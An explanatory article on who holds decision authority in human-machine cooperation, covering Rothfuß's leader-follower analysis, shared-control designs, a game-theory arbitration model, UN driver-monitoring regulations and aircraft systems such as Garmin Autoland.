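# Human leader, machine follower: who decides in human-machine cooperation, and why liability and acceptance favour this arrangement

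## What does it mean for a human to lead and a machine to follow?

In human-machine cooperation, a person and an automated system work on the same task, and at times they must settle on one course of action although they favour different ones. A car at a junction is a simple case. Rothfuß (2022), in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis in control engineering from Karlsruhe, works through an example with a highly automated car in a city with a grid of streets. Turning right leads to the destination in 80 units of time, but there is a delay of 40 at the junction itself. Going straight on takes 140, with no delay at the junction. Turning left takes 390, with a short delay of 10. The car's software counts only the time to the destination, so it rates the right turn highest. The driver cares only about avoiding the queue and would rather go straight on. (A machine's "preference",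 here and in the engineering literature, is just the option that its program scores highest.)

Most designs settle such a decision conflict with a rule called the leader-follower paradigm. One partner, nearly always the human, is the leader and decides. The follower may propose its own preference, but it can act on that preference without the leader's consent only if the leader is absent. The car may recommend turning right, for instance on a display, but if the driver still chooses straight on, the car goes straight on and arrives later than it could have. A driver who has fainted, or who doesn't answer before the car reaches the junction, can also count as absent. The rule applies regardless of which partner has the better information.

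### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

To lead is to hold authority, the right to decide or act within the joint task. Rothfuß treats authority as a ranking, in which a lower-ranking partner's actions take effect only if the partner above breaks down or has already reached its goal. Authority is easily confused with ability and control. Ability is the capacity to carry out a task or part of it, whether or not one has the right to. Control is the influence a partner actually has on events, and it normally requires a loop of perceiving the situation, selecting an action and acting.

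Responsibility means being answerable for an outcome, legally or morally. People take it on beforehand as a duty, and others assign it afterwards as blame or a penalty. Rothfuß notes that responsibility, unlike authority, raises the question of liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Rothfuß leaves that question out of the thesis, which is a technical one.

Ability, authority, control and responsibility can be divided differently between leader and follower, as two everyday pairs show. When a parent and a small child walk hand in hand towards a busy road, the parent is better at judging traffic and has more authority over when to cross. If something goes wrong, people hold the parent completely responsible. A horse is stronger and faster than its rider, so the follower has the greater ability to move. The rider still has the higher authority, and controls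 the horse closely with a tight rein or more indirectly with a loose one. In a sudden emergency the horse may react before the rider notices any danger, and for that moment their roles reverse. The rider keeps most of the responsibility, and the breeder or owner shares it only if the horse behaves outside the range that people accept in horses. An automated car is more like the horse than the child, with its manufacturer in the position of the breeder.

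Designers of cooperative systems want these four things to be consistent with one another. The core of the demand is an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability, authority, control and responsibility each refer to a share of the task. Nobody should be responsible for more of the task than they had the authority to control, or have the authority to control more than they are able to. Ability includes resources such as time, so a skilled driver with a fraction of a second to react may not have it. Control should lie with a partner who has both the ability and the authority, and whoever had more control should carry more of the responsibility. A car that does all the driving while the human keeps all the responsibility would be an extreme breach of these principles.

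Human leadership can conflict with this ordering. HAVEit, a European research project that put highly automated driving into demonstrator cars and trucks around 2010, let the automation take over when an emergency left the driver too little time to react. The driver could still take back control, but was hardly able to use it at that moment. The engineers knowingly accepted this mismatch because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the machine.

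### The levels of a task

"Who leads?" may have several answers for a single journey, because driving is a stack of tasks. Rothfuß distinguishes four levels:

- On the decomposition level, a partner works out which manoeuvres are available on the way from A to B, such as turning left or overtaking.
- On the decision level, it picks one of them by some standard, such as least travel time or least steering effort. It must do so before the current manoeuvre ends, and must think again if the situation changes significantly.
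- On the trajectory level, it plans the exact path for that manoeuvre, with safe distances to obstacles.
- On the action level, it moves the steering wheel and pedals.

Each level passes its result down as a requirement for the next, and word of success or failure travels back up.

The conflict at the junction belongs to the decision level. A driver can lead at this level and do nothing at the lower ones. In some designs, the car has no steering wheel or pedals, and the driver only chooses manoeuvres through an interface. Conversely, electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, has no part in choosing where the car goes, yet it is one of the few systems that Rothfuß lists as having higher authority than the human.

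The levels also differ in how badly they need a leader. On the action level a computer can simply mix what the two partners do. In a review of robots and other devices that people steer with muscle or brain signals, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common formula:

final command = (1 − α) × human command + α × machine command

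The commands may be forces, velocities or positions, and α is the machine's share of the blend, from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full machine control). Blending works well enough when the two partners push in slightly different directions. It fails when they choose different turns, because an equal mix of "left" and "right" sends the car straight on, which neither partner chose and where there may be no road. At the decision level one option must be chosen, so a design needs either a rule about who prevails or a procedure for reaching agreement.

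A disagreement left unresolved at the decision level tends to reappear at the control level. Inga, Ruess and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine Symbiosis*, point out that incompatible goals lead human and machine to work against each other at the controls. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes a fatal example, the crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya in 1994. During the final approach, the pilot unintentionally commanded the autopilot to go around (break off the landing and climb). The pilot then decided to land, but did not follow the correct procedure for cancelling the command. The autopilot treated the pilot's downward input as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger adjustment of the stabiliser. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft stalled. A human was in command throughout, but this did not prevent the crash because the autopilot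 never received the decision to land as a command.

### Four ways of allotting authority

Rothfuß sorts existing designs into four groups by how much authority the machine has at the decision level. In designs with a fixed leader, the rule from the junction applies unchanged. The leader is usually the human, though in a few designs the automation leads.

Decision support gives the machine a more active part. It presents options, often with a recommendation, and the human picks. The support can also be physical. Rothfuß describes an assistance system by Della Penna and colleagues for drivers who must swerve and can do so in several ways. The system makes the steering wheel less stiff to encourage a faster choice, but the driver can compensate and steer as he or she likes. In their experiment, drivers crashed less and responded sooner.

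In other designs, authority shifts during the task. The machine moves from follower towards leader as long as the human goes along with it, and gives way when the human objects. Thobbi and colleagues tried a similar approach with a robot and a person lifting a table together. The robot switched between reacting to the person's movements and acting ahead of them, depending on how confident it was in its predictions, and this improved the pair's performance. A car that monitors the driver's attention could take over the choice of manoeuvre when the driver became distracted and hand it back when the distraction ended, even if its software had good grounds for a different choice.

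When human and machine have equal authority, neither leads. Each forms a preference, and the two then have to reach an agreement. Rothfuß calls this arrangement "emancipated" and sets out to develop it in the thesis. Rothfuß, like Inga and colleagues, still gives only the human the power to switch the machine off.

The first three groups are more alike than their labels suggest. Rothfuß regards most decision support as a form of human leadership, and where authority shifts, the human's objection still prevails. The human therefore makes the final decision in most designs outside the equal-authority group. An exception is the support system that Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues built for an operator who steers a robot through a brain-computer interface. The automation makes the final choice of direction because the interface is so slow that the operator's wishes may arrive too late.

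### Origins in aviation

The case for human leadership predates the highly automated car. Inagaki attributes the principle that the human must keep final authority over the automation to two American writers on aviation, David Woods and Charles Billings. Woods argued for it in a paper for a 1988 workshop that NASA held with regulators and industry. Norman and Orlady (1989) edited the workshop's proceedings, *Flight deck automation*. Billings argued for it in his 1997 book, *Aviation Automation*, which grew out of earlier technical papers.

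*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, an earlier NASA memorandum by Billings (1991), sets out the reasoning. By then, highly automated airliners with a crew of two had been flying for ten years, and American accident rates had held level or fallen. But investigators had begun to see a new class of accident, which arose from the interaction between crews and their automation. Billings accepted automation in airliners but called for it to be "human-centered", meaning that it should work cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives.

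Billings starts from the pilot's ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, which US regulations match by giving the pilot in command practically unlimited authority. To command, Billings argues, the pilot must be involved in the operation, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which is possible only if it behaves predictably. The automation must monitor the pilot too, since humans also fail, and each needs information about the other's intent. In the terms of the ordering above, Billings takes the pilot's responsibility as given, matches it with authority, and then lists what designers must provide to give the pilot the ability to command.

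Billings also had a practical reason for keeping a human in the cockpit at all. Weather is only partly predictable, aircraft sometimes fail in ways no designer foresaw, and people, unlike the computers of 1991, can reason through a new problem.

The principle later became a design rule. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has a standard for designing equipment around its users. The standard's chapter *Automation* forbids automated systems to remove the user from command, on the grounds that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. It credits the rule to Billings.

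Farhadi and colleagues say human leadership is still a central principle in many designs for shared autonomy, a newer field in which a person and a partly autonomous machine steer together. They grant that AI can be remarkably good at perception and execution, but argue that it often lacks the common sense and grasp of human values needed in unpredictable settings. In their account, the human sets the goals, makes the strategic decisions and supervises, rather than issuing constant low-level commands. In 2021, however, Inga and colleagues described permanent human leadership as an approach that had been widespread "previously", and saw an obvious deficiency in it whenever the machine has more information than the human.

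Rothfuß gives three reasons why most designs still put the human in the lead. The arrangement is simple, because the designer need not account for human behaviour when programming the machine. It is meant to keep liability clear, because a human who leads remains responsible for the whole system's decisions. It is also meant to win acceptance, because the machine does not disturb people with decisions that contradict their own.

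## How is a joint decision made when the human leads?

The simplicity of human leadership is easiest to see in a single decision. Driver and car each rank the manoeuvres on offer, the car may display its favourite, the driver chooses, and the car carries out the choice. In short:

- If the human is present, the outcome is the human's choice.
- If the human is absent, the outcome is the machine's choice.

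When both partners favour the same option, the rule yields that option whoever leads, so leadership makes a difference only in a decision conflict.

Rothfuß applied the rule in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself through a grid of streets, and at each junction the software and the person in the driver's seat had to settle on a direction. The driver had three seconds to look at the traffic ahead and at a map, then touched a direction on a screen. The car immediately displayed its own preference. For up to nine seconds, until the car entered the junction, either of them could propose another direction. In the human-led version, the car accepted the driver's choice without resistance, while in the machine-led version it kept to its own choice whatever the driver proposed.

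Rothfuß had the driver choose first so that people would take part from the start instead of reacting just before the deadline, and notes that in other applications it may be better for the car to propose first. The order matters even when the human has the last word. The car's preferred option works as a recommendation if it appears before the driver has chosen, but afterwards it works as an objection, and the driver must reopen a decision to use it.

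### The junction example in numbers

The city junction described earlier shows that leadership can have drawbacks. Rothfuß gives each manoeuvre a score between 0 and 1. The car's score is the shortest available time to the destination divided by the time with that manoeuvre. In this example Rothfuß also simulates the driver, whose score is 1 minus the manoeuvre's share of all the delays at the junction. The car's score for going straight on is therefore 80/140, or 0.57, and the driver's score for turning right is 1 − 40/50, or 0.20.

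| Manoeuvre | Time to goal | Local delay | Driver's score | Car's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 390 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Straight on | 140 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Right | 80 | 40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The rule about who leads now settles the matter:

| Leader | Manoeuvre | Wait at the junction | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Straight on | 0 | 140 |
| Machine | Right | 40 | 120 |
| Human, but absent | Right | 40 | 120 |

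Human leadership costs 20 units of travel time. (The total adds the wait to the time to goal. Rothfuß's wording also allows a reading on which the 80 already includes the queue. The cost is then 60, and the right turn is the quickest on either reading.)

Those 20 units are not a loss for a driver who chose straight on because they hate queues; that driver got the better outcome. But if the driver wanted to arrive early and chose straight on because only the queue was visible, the choice was a mistake that the car could have prevented by showing the times for the whole route. Rothfuß calls agreement through shared information "trivial" because if both partners have the same goal, the same facts and the same capacity to process them, they will form the same preference, and it no longer matters who has authority. Rothfuß thinks this is highly unlikely in practice, since situations are usually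 too complex, and the channels between human and machine too narrow, for the two to share everything in time.

Now suppose the car's information is wrong. A lorry has blocked the right turn and the true delay there is 100, but the car's software still uses 40. The car still favours right, and the driver, who can see the lorry, still favours straight on. The right turn now takes 180 in total, against 140 for straight on. Human leadership therefore saves 40 units, which would be lost if the car led or acted for an absent driver. Human leadership becomes the better arrangement once the true delay exceeds 60.

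The example also shows how often the car can be wrong before the driver should lead. Suppose the delay is 100 on a fraction p of trips and 40 on the rest, and the car always assumes 40. The trip always takes 140 if the human leads and averages 120 + 60p if the machine leads. These are equal when p is one third, so on travel time alone the machine should lead if it makes this error on fewer than one trip in three. But neither partner can work this out at the junction, because the car does not detect its own error and the driver does not know the times for the rest of the route.

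Rothfuß built the same problem into the simulator. The car had information about traffic on the whole grid, but some of its information about the next junction was false, to imitate sensor delay. The driver saw the next junction correctly but nothing beyond it. A car in the way delayed the trip by 3.6 seconds and a lorry by 29 seconds, which was twice the driving time between junctions. At 29 of the grid's junctions, the driver and the car had strong, opposite preferences, and at 14 of those the car had false information. Any leader fixed in advance, human or machine, would therefore be the wrong choice at some of these junctions.

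### Proposals, defaults and vetoes

Under this rule the human prevails, but designs that follow it differ a good deal in how much the machine does before the human decides and in what happens if the human says nothing.

In the simplest version, such as Rothfuß's human-led design, the machine makes a proposal that has no further effect. The proposal is more prominent in conduct-by-wire, a concept for cars in which drivers order manoeuvres instead of steering. An interface shows the available manoeuvres, marks the one the software recommends, and registers the driver's choice. Engineers have built such interfaces with touchscreens, head-up displays and gesture recognition. The driver makes the final decision on every manoeuvre, but must keep giving orders throughout the journey.

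A default reduces the work of approving each action. Rothfuß describes a design by Baltzer and colleagues in which the car proposes an action and carries it out unless the driver vetoes it first. Doing nothing counts as approval, but the driver still has the final say.

*Towards Cooperative Driving*, by Walch, Sieber and colleagues at Ulm University, by contrast describes a car that never treats the driver's silence as permission to carry out one of its proposals. The car drives itself and consults the driver only when it reaches the limits of its software, for example when something blocks the lane. Its sensors may register a parked car, a breakdown and an accident as the same stationary object, whereas a person can usually tell them apart at a glance. The car explains the problem and offers a short list of options, such as turning off before the obstacle, passing it on the left, or handing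 over control. If the driver picks a manoeuvre, the car carries it out. If the driver rejects the list or doesn't answer, the car asks the driver to take over, and if there is still no reaction, it stops.

This kind of design works only if people assess the situation before they choose. Walch and colleagues tested it in a simulator with 32 participants, most of them students, who watched videos while the car drove. Each participant met a broken-down car 12 times and had 18 seconds to deal with it each time. In some trials the car proposed a right turn despite a no-entry sign, so a driver who accepted without checking would have broken the law. The participants handled every situation safely and reported that they had assessed it first and had not relied blindly on the system. The evidence that they assessed it first is their own report, and people who meet the same obstacle 12 times in about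 an hour have good reason to watch for it.

In a later experiment, it was less clear who had the final say. *Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) studied a car stuck behind a slower one that blocks its sensors, so that it cannot tell whether anything is coming the other way. The car offers to overtake, and the driver, who may have a better view, checks the road and approves. As the car moves out, its sensors see further. If they detect oncoming traffic, the car overrides the driver's approval, cancels the manoeuvre and announces the reason. The driver can also cancel, even if the sensors have detected nothing. The driver therefore decides whether to start, but once the car is moving out, neither partner can insist on continuing if the other cancels.

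The experiment, again with 32 participants, also compared two ways of giving consent. In one, the driver clicked a button to approve and clicked again to cancel. In the other, the driver held the button down until the car had reached the oncoming lane, which took two or three seconds, and let go to cancel. Participants cancelled faster by letting go, so Walch and colleagues judged this version safer. Most participants checked the traffic before approving, but they looked in the rear mirror less in the more demanding situations. This is a weakness in any design that relies on human approval, because a driver can approve without checking, and the car can't detect this unless it monitors the driver's gaze, which the researchers recommend.

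### Robots that lead until someone objects

When two partners hold the same object, they may simply push, without one proposing a movement and the other approving it. Mörtl and colleagues (2012) worked on robots that carry a workpiece together with a person, and used the person's force in place of an explicit answer. As Rothfuß describes the method, the robot gradually contributes more as long as the two forces point the same way, and contributes less when they don't. In experiments, the pairs performed better, but participants found the robot's adaptation hard to understand.

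The human has the last word here as well, but it takes time to arrive. In the blending formula given earlier, suppose that α, the robot's share, has risen to 0.8 during a long stretch of agreement. The person now wants to go left and pulls with a force of 10, while the robot pushes right with a force of 10. The result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to the right. The object keeps moving the robot's way until α has dropped below 0.5. A designer can make the share fall faster, but then a stumble or a moment's hesitation will also count as an objection. (The numbers are only an illustration. Mörtl's robots shared out real forces, not weighted commands.)

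Later work in the same line of research tried to recognise the person's intention, and then to predict their movement with a statistical model. The most advanced version adjusted the robot's dominance according to how uncertain its prediction was and how risky the joint action was. Participants found this robot more helpful, and it reduced their effort. Corredor and colleagues applied a similar idea to remote control. Their assisting force changed with how well the operator's force agreed with it, and their explicit aim was to keep the operator in the lead.

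The same adjustable share appears in cars. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 200 works, describes systems that add the driver's input to the machine's with a weight that is either fixed or changes continuously. Some systems let people set the weight by hand, and others adjust it automatically to the driver's state. A driver who sets the weight decides how much control to hand over, whereas automatic adjustment makes the driver's authority depend on how the software assesses the driver. In the "H-mode", a design modelled on horse riding, the driver mostly keeps that choice. Gripping the wheel tightly lowers the degree of automation, like taking up the reins, and a button raises or lowers it. The car changes the degree automatically only in an emergency.

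### What the designer is spared

A system in which the human leads takes little work to program, because the software doesn't need to model how people make decisions, how stubborn they are, or what would persuade them to give in.

In the negotiating version of the simulator car, Rothfuß had the software estimate how much weight the driver gave to the whole route as against the local queue, and how quickly the driver was likely to concede. With six possible values for each, the software had to keep track of 36 combinations while the driver was still deciding. Rothfuß also knew of no general model of how people reason when they negotiate, and had to develop and test models of how they concede before building the car's software on them. If a negotiation reached the deadline without agreement, one of Rothfuß's two negotiating designs carried out the human's choice and the other the machine's,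 so both still had a leader as a last resort. When the human leads, there is always exactly one decision by the time the car reaches the junction, provided the software can tell whether the driver is present.

A car that shares the steering with its driver also needs a model of the driver, which makes it harder to build than a car that only follows orders. Wang and colleagues say the driver's thinking, control strategy and decisions should be modelled precisely, and they list driver models that engineers have used for purposes ranging from lane keeping to preventing rollovers.

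But the follower can do without a model of the human only in the simplest form of the rule. Designers who want the follower to be useful soon bring the model back. Suehiro and colleagues built an assistant for drivers merging into a lane. It uses a model of how drivers choose gaps to predict which gap the driver will take, then proposes a speed. Fern and colleagues developed a software assistant that observes what a person does, infers the goal and picks actions to help. In both cases the human still leads, and the model is there to make the follower's suggestions useful. This seems to work. Drivers in Suehiro's experiment found the decision easier, and people in Fern's simulated environments had to do substantially less.

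Without such a model, the driver has to compare the options. Rothfuß points out that a human leader may have too little information to decide well, or more than he or she can process. A car that only lists three turns and waits is simple to program because it leaves the comparison to a driver who has a few seconds to make it. Simplicity is therefore a sound but limited reason for human leadership. It explains why engineers start with this design, particularly where decisions are easy for a person and mistakes do little harm, but not whether the human's choice will be the better one.

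### "Leader" and "follower" in game theory

Game theory uses "leader" and "follower" differently. In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first and commits to that move. The follower observes the move and then does whatever is best for itself. The leader has no right to decide what the follower does, and can only choose its first move with the follower's reaction in mind.

*An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) gives a small game in which the two meanings lead to different outcomes. A human and an AI each choose between actions A and B. Each cell lists the human's payoff first, then the AI's.

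| | AI plays A | AI plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Human plays A | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Human plays B | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

The human is the Stackelberg leader and moves first. If the human commits to A, the AI would get 1 from playing A and 2 from playing B, so it plays B and the human gets 0. If the human commits to B, the AI would get 0 from A and 3 from B, so it again plays B and the human gets 1. The human therefore does best by committing to B.

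If the human has the right to decide for both, the human picks the cell where both play A, and the AI has to comply. The human then gets 3, and the AI gets 1 instead of the 3 it would otherwise have had. In this game, only authority over the AI's action changes the outcome. Without it, both play B whether the human moves first, the AI moves first, or both move at once, so the human gains nothing by moving first.

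A driver choosing a turn is a leader in the second sense. Car and driver share a single outcome, so once the driver has chosen, the car can no longer pursue its own preference. The Stackelberg sense fits steering better, because both partners keep acting. Wang and colleagues describe controllers that take the driver's inputs as given and compute the machine's input that best meets a stated objective. Such a controller reacts to the driver, as a Stackelberg follower does. Whether it also obeys the driver depends on the objective its engineers chose. The autopilot in the Nagoya accident described earlier reacted to every push the pilot made on the controls, but worked against it.

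Moving first can also give a machine influence when it has no authority. Suppose the car at the junction announces a default, which it will carry out unless the driver objects, and objecting takes effort equivalent to 0.3 on the scale of the scores above. If the car announces the right turn, the driver objects, because straight on is worth 0.8 more to him or her. If the car announces the left turn, the driver accepts it, because straight on is worth only 0.2 more. The driver can overrule the car in both cases, but software that favoured the left turn could still secure it by making it the default. Making it easier to object reduces this influence, which is another argument for a button that cancels when the driver lets go.

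### A formal model of human arbitration

Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó present their game to motivate a model of their own, which they call human arbitration. At every step a human and an AI each propose an action, and a rule determines whose proposal to carry out. If one of them proposes nothing, the other's action goes ahead, much as with an absent leader. If both propose something, the rule compares how often each has chosen the various actions in that situation before. It does so with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

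D = S((P + Q)/2) − ½S(P) − ½S(Q)

P and Q are the two sets of frequencies, and S is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. With logarithms to base 2, D runs from 0, when the habits are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Two thresholds then divide this range:

- When D is at or below the lower threshold, the AI's action goes ahead.
- When D is at or above the upper threshold, the human's action goes ahead.
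- In between, chance decides, and the human's action goes ahead with probability D. The random draw stands in for a real person's decision to step in, which a simulation cannot know beforehand.

If a human picks the first of two actions 90% of the time and an AI picks it 10% of the time, their divergence is 0.53. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.85, one of the settings in the paper, the human's action goes ahead in 53% of such steps.

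According to the paper, the human keeps final authority over what happens, but the rule doesn't fully ensure this because it compares past habits instead of the two current proposals. Suppose a human picks the first action 80% of the time and an AI picks it 60% of the time. Their divergence is only 0.03, well within the range the rule treats as agreement, so the AI's action always goes ahead. But if the two choose independently, they will propose different actions in 44% of steps, and in all of those the AI's action overrides the human's.

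The simulations involved two situations, two actions and no real people. The human's and the AI's habits usually still differed after 200 steps, but by 15,000 steps they matched in most of the settings tried. Once they match, the AI carries out nearly every action. The habits converge partly because the AI shifts its own towards whichever action goes ahead, including the human's. But the simulated human also learns, and only in the zone of agreement, where the AI's action always goes ahead. Some of the convergence may therefore come from the human adapting to the AI.

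## When may the machine act because the human is absent?

Under human leadership, the machine may act on its own preference only when the human is absent. This exception can put the machine in charge at the most dangerous moments of a journey, and it works only if the machine can recognise absence. Absence may mean that the driver's seat is empty, that the driver is unconscious, that the driver is awake but attending to something else, or that the driver does not answer before a decision is due.

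### How a machine detects an absent human

The easiest case of human absence is an empty driver's seat. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h while the driver may use the car's screens for other things. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the system must start a "transition demand", a request to take over. Failing to detect an absence is much worse than a false alarm, because nobody can take over when the system reaches its limits. A false alarm is still a nuisance, since the demand ends only when the driver takes over or the car begins to stop.

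Unconsciousness is harder to detect, because the software has to infer it from missing signs of wakefulness. Regulation 157 lists examples of these signs, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements and use of the driver's controls. A driver counts as unavailable unless at least two signs have each confirmed within the last 30 seconds that he or she is available. Requiring two reduces the risk that one faulty reading makes an unconscious driver seem awake, but it causes more false alarms for people who sit very still. With a shorter window, the software would notice a collapse sooner but bother healthy drivers more often.

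Systems detect distraction mainly from the driver's gaze and hands. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Under the regulation, drivers count as disengaged when they let go of the wheel or look away from the areas relevant to driving, which do not include the dashboard. A driver who looks back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds can count as engaged again. The regulation acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere. False alarms are also a problem, because drivers who hear too many warnings learn to ignore them.

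Absence depends on what the human is supposed to be doing. A driver watching a film on the car's screen counts as available under Regulation 157, as long as he or she can respond to a demand to take over, but would count as disengaged within seconds under Regulation 171.

A timer can detect that the driver hasn't answered, but not why. The driver may have missed the question, may still be weighing the options, or may have fainted. If the machine acts too early, it takes the decision from a driver who was about to make it, but if it waits too long, the car reaches the junction with no decision made.

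A driver's grip can be equally ambiguous. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues from an Aachen group that includes Frank Flemisch describe a prototype of the H-mode, in which the driver's grip sets the degree of automation. Sensors in a side-stick measure whether the driver is touching it and how firmly. If the driver lets go and the road is suitable, the automation takes over the driving entirely. Because a driver who faints also lets go, the prototype treats distraction, drowsiness and failure to respond as separate triggers.

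### From the first warning to a safe stop

If the signs of absence persist, a typical system warns the driver, warns more strongly, takes control, stops the vehicle and eventually lets the driver take over again. The two UN regulations time these steps differently. The figures below come from the version of Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023 and the original 2024 text of Regulation 171.

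| Step | Regulation 157: the system drives | Regulation 171: the driver supervises, but looks away |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | As soon as the driver counts as unavailable, up to 30 s after the last signs of availability | After 5 s at the latest |
| Stronger warning | Demand to take over within 15 s, more urgent within another 4 s | Within 3 s, then an alert to take manual control within another 5 s |
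| Safe stop begins | No sooner than 10 s after the demand | No later than 10 s after the first stronger warning |
| Afterwards | System unavailable until the next engine start | System locked for the rest of the trip, at least if this happens more than once |

If a driver loses consciousness immediately after the last sign of wakefulness and the car uses all the time that Regulation 157 allows for warnings, at least 55 seconds pass before the car begins its safe stop. At 130 km/h, it covers almost 2 km in that time. Under Regulation 171, a driver who looks away and never looks back can travel for at most 18 seconds, or about 650 m at that speed. The longer delay is tolerable only because a car approved under Regulation 157 must be able to handle the traffic by itself in the meantime. For the same reason, Regulation 157 can guarantee the driver a minimum time to respond, while Regulation 171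 sets a maximum.

In a car that already drives itself, the machine takes over the decision to end the journey. Regulation 157 calls the stop a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car switches on its hazard lights and should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 160 m. The car may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver. If it is capable of changing lanes during the manoeuvre, it should do so where needed to reach a safer place. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. After a severe failure of the car or the system, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

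These rules are still changing. In January 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft second series of amendments to Regulation 171. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, Norway welcomed the draft's better driver monitoring but had reservations about allowing more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the system starts itself, which could make assistance too much like automated driving. An April proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let systems operate without asking the driver to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. Systems would then rely more on monitoring the driver's eyes to detect absence. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in May Germany proposed requiring manufacturers to describe what the system does if the driver becomes disengaged halfway through a manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs'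 *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

A sequence that lasts 18 or 55 seconds is too slow when a collision is imminent, so Baltzer and colleagues designed a faster one, which they call decoupling. If the car is closing quickly on an obstacle and the driver does nothing, the driver first feels two ticks through the control device, then vibration and a growing force away from the obstacle. Finally, the driver's input no longer affects the car, and the automation brakes or swerves. A similar sequence, the "virtual gravel trap", counters a car's drift out of its lane. The trigger is the lack of any action to improve the situation, so the system does not have to determine whether the driver is asleep, distracted or slow to react.

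Baltzer and colleagues warn that an escalation that starts too early produces a "cry-wolf" effect, while one that starts too late may not prevent the accident. They tested the prototype in a simulator with 20 people aged 19 to 34, who rated the timing of its mode changes at 3.95 on a scale from 1 (too late) to 7 (too early), almost exactly in the middle. But the participants were young and alert, and they were judging ordinary mode changes. The researchers wrote that the decoupling scheme still needed experiments.

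In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues extend the argument to drivers who are awake but out of time. Their system normally settles a conflict through "arbitration", a fast negotiation between driver and automation over the controls. If there is no time for that, the arbitration software decides by itself to brake, or to move into the next lane if it is free. In one of their examples, a driver has begun to overtake when the car in front brakes sharply while another approaches from behind in the next lane. The driver can't watch both cars at once, but the sensors can. In effect the driver is absent from only one part of the task. That absence justifies a warning about what the driver cannot see, but overruling a driver who is responding needs a stronger reason.

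### Aircraft that act for their pilots

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with a system of this kind, automatic ground collision avoidance, partly because pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out during training over Arizona. Like decoupling, it needs no sensor for consciousness. It waits until a capable pilot would almost certainly have acted, which keeps false alarms rare but leaves very little margin.

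Garmin's Autoland acts earlier and does much more. It selects an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, traces it to a 1999 crash that killed all six people on board a Learjet. The plane had lost cabin pressure and flown on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew. A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button, and it can also start by itself, for example after a sustained automatic descent triggered by low cabin pressure.

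Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. Autoland engaged, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft near Denver. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported that neither pilot was incapacitated, and the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both had put on their oxygen masks immediately. An early account collected in the OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) had wrongly described the pilot as incapacitated.

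The pilots chose to leave the system engaged. According to the operator's statement, quoted by AIN, their reasons included cloud, mountains, ice, the unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. They could cancel Autoland, but they could not take back only part of the task. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of them saying they could transmit only on the emergency frequency.

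The system offered a conscious crew so little because Garmin and the FAA had certified it on the assumption that the crew would be incapacitated. The Air Current reports that this assumption allowed Garmin to meet lower reliability standards than those for airliners' automatic landing systems, which made Autoland affordable for smaller aircraft. Garmin also designed the screen to keep frightened passengers away from the flight controls and the button that disconnects the autopilot. The aircraft's manual restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation and does not warn that the system cannot break off a landing and try again.

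A calculation with invented numbers shows why absence matters so much to the standard. Suppose that Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100, a conscious crew 999 times in 1,000, and an unconscious crew never. Using Autoland would then make a crash ten times as likely if the crew is conscious, but would save almost every flight if the crew is unconscious. Let q be the probability that the crew is unconscious when the cabin loses pressure. Autoland succeeds with probability 0.99, and the crew with probability 0.999 × (1 − q). These are equal when q is about 0.009, so Autoland should engage if there is even a 1% chance that the crew is unconscious. Engaging on the King Air was therefore reasonable even though both pilots were conscious, especially as they could cancel it.

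### Does silence count as consent?

The King Air's crew had decided to use Autoland, so they did not cancel it. An unconscious crew would not have cancelled it either. The lack of a cancellation can therefore mean that the crew consents or that they are unable to respond, and the machine needs other evidence to distinguish the two.

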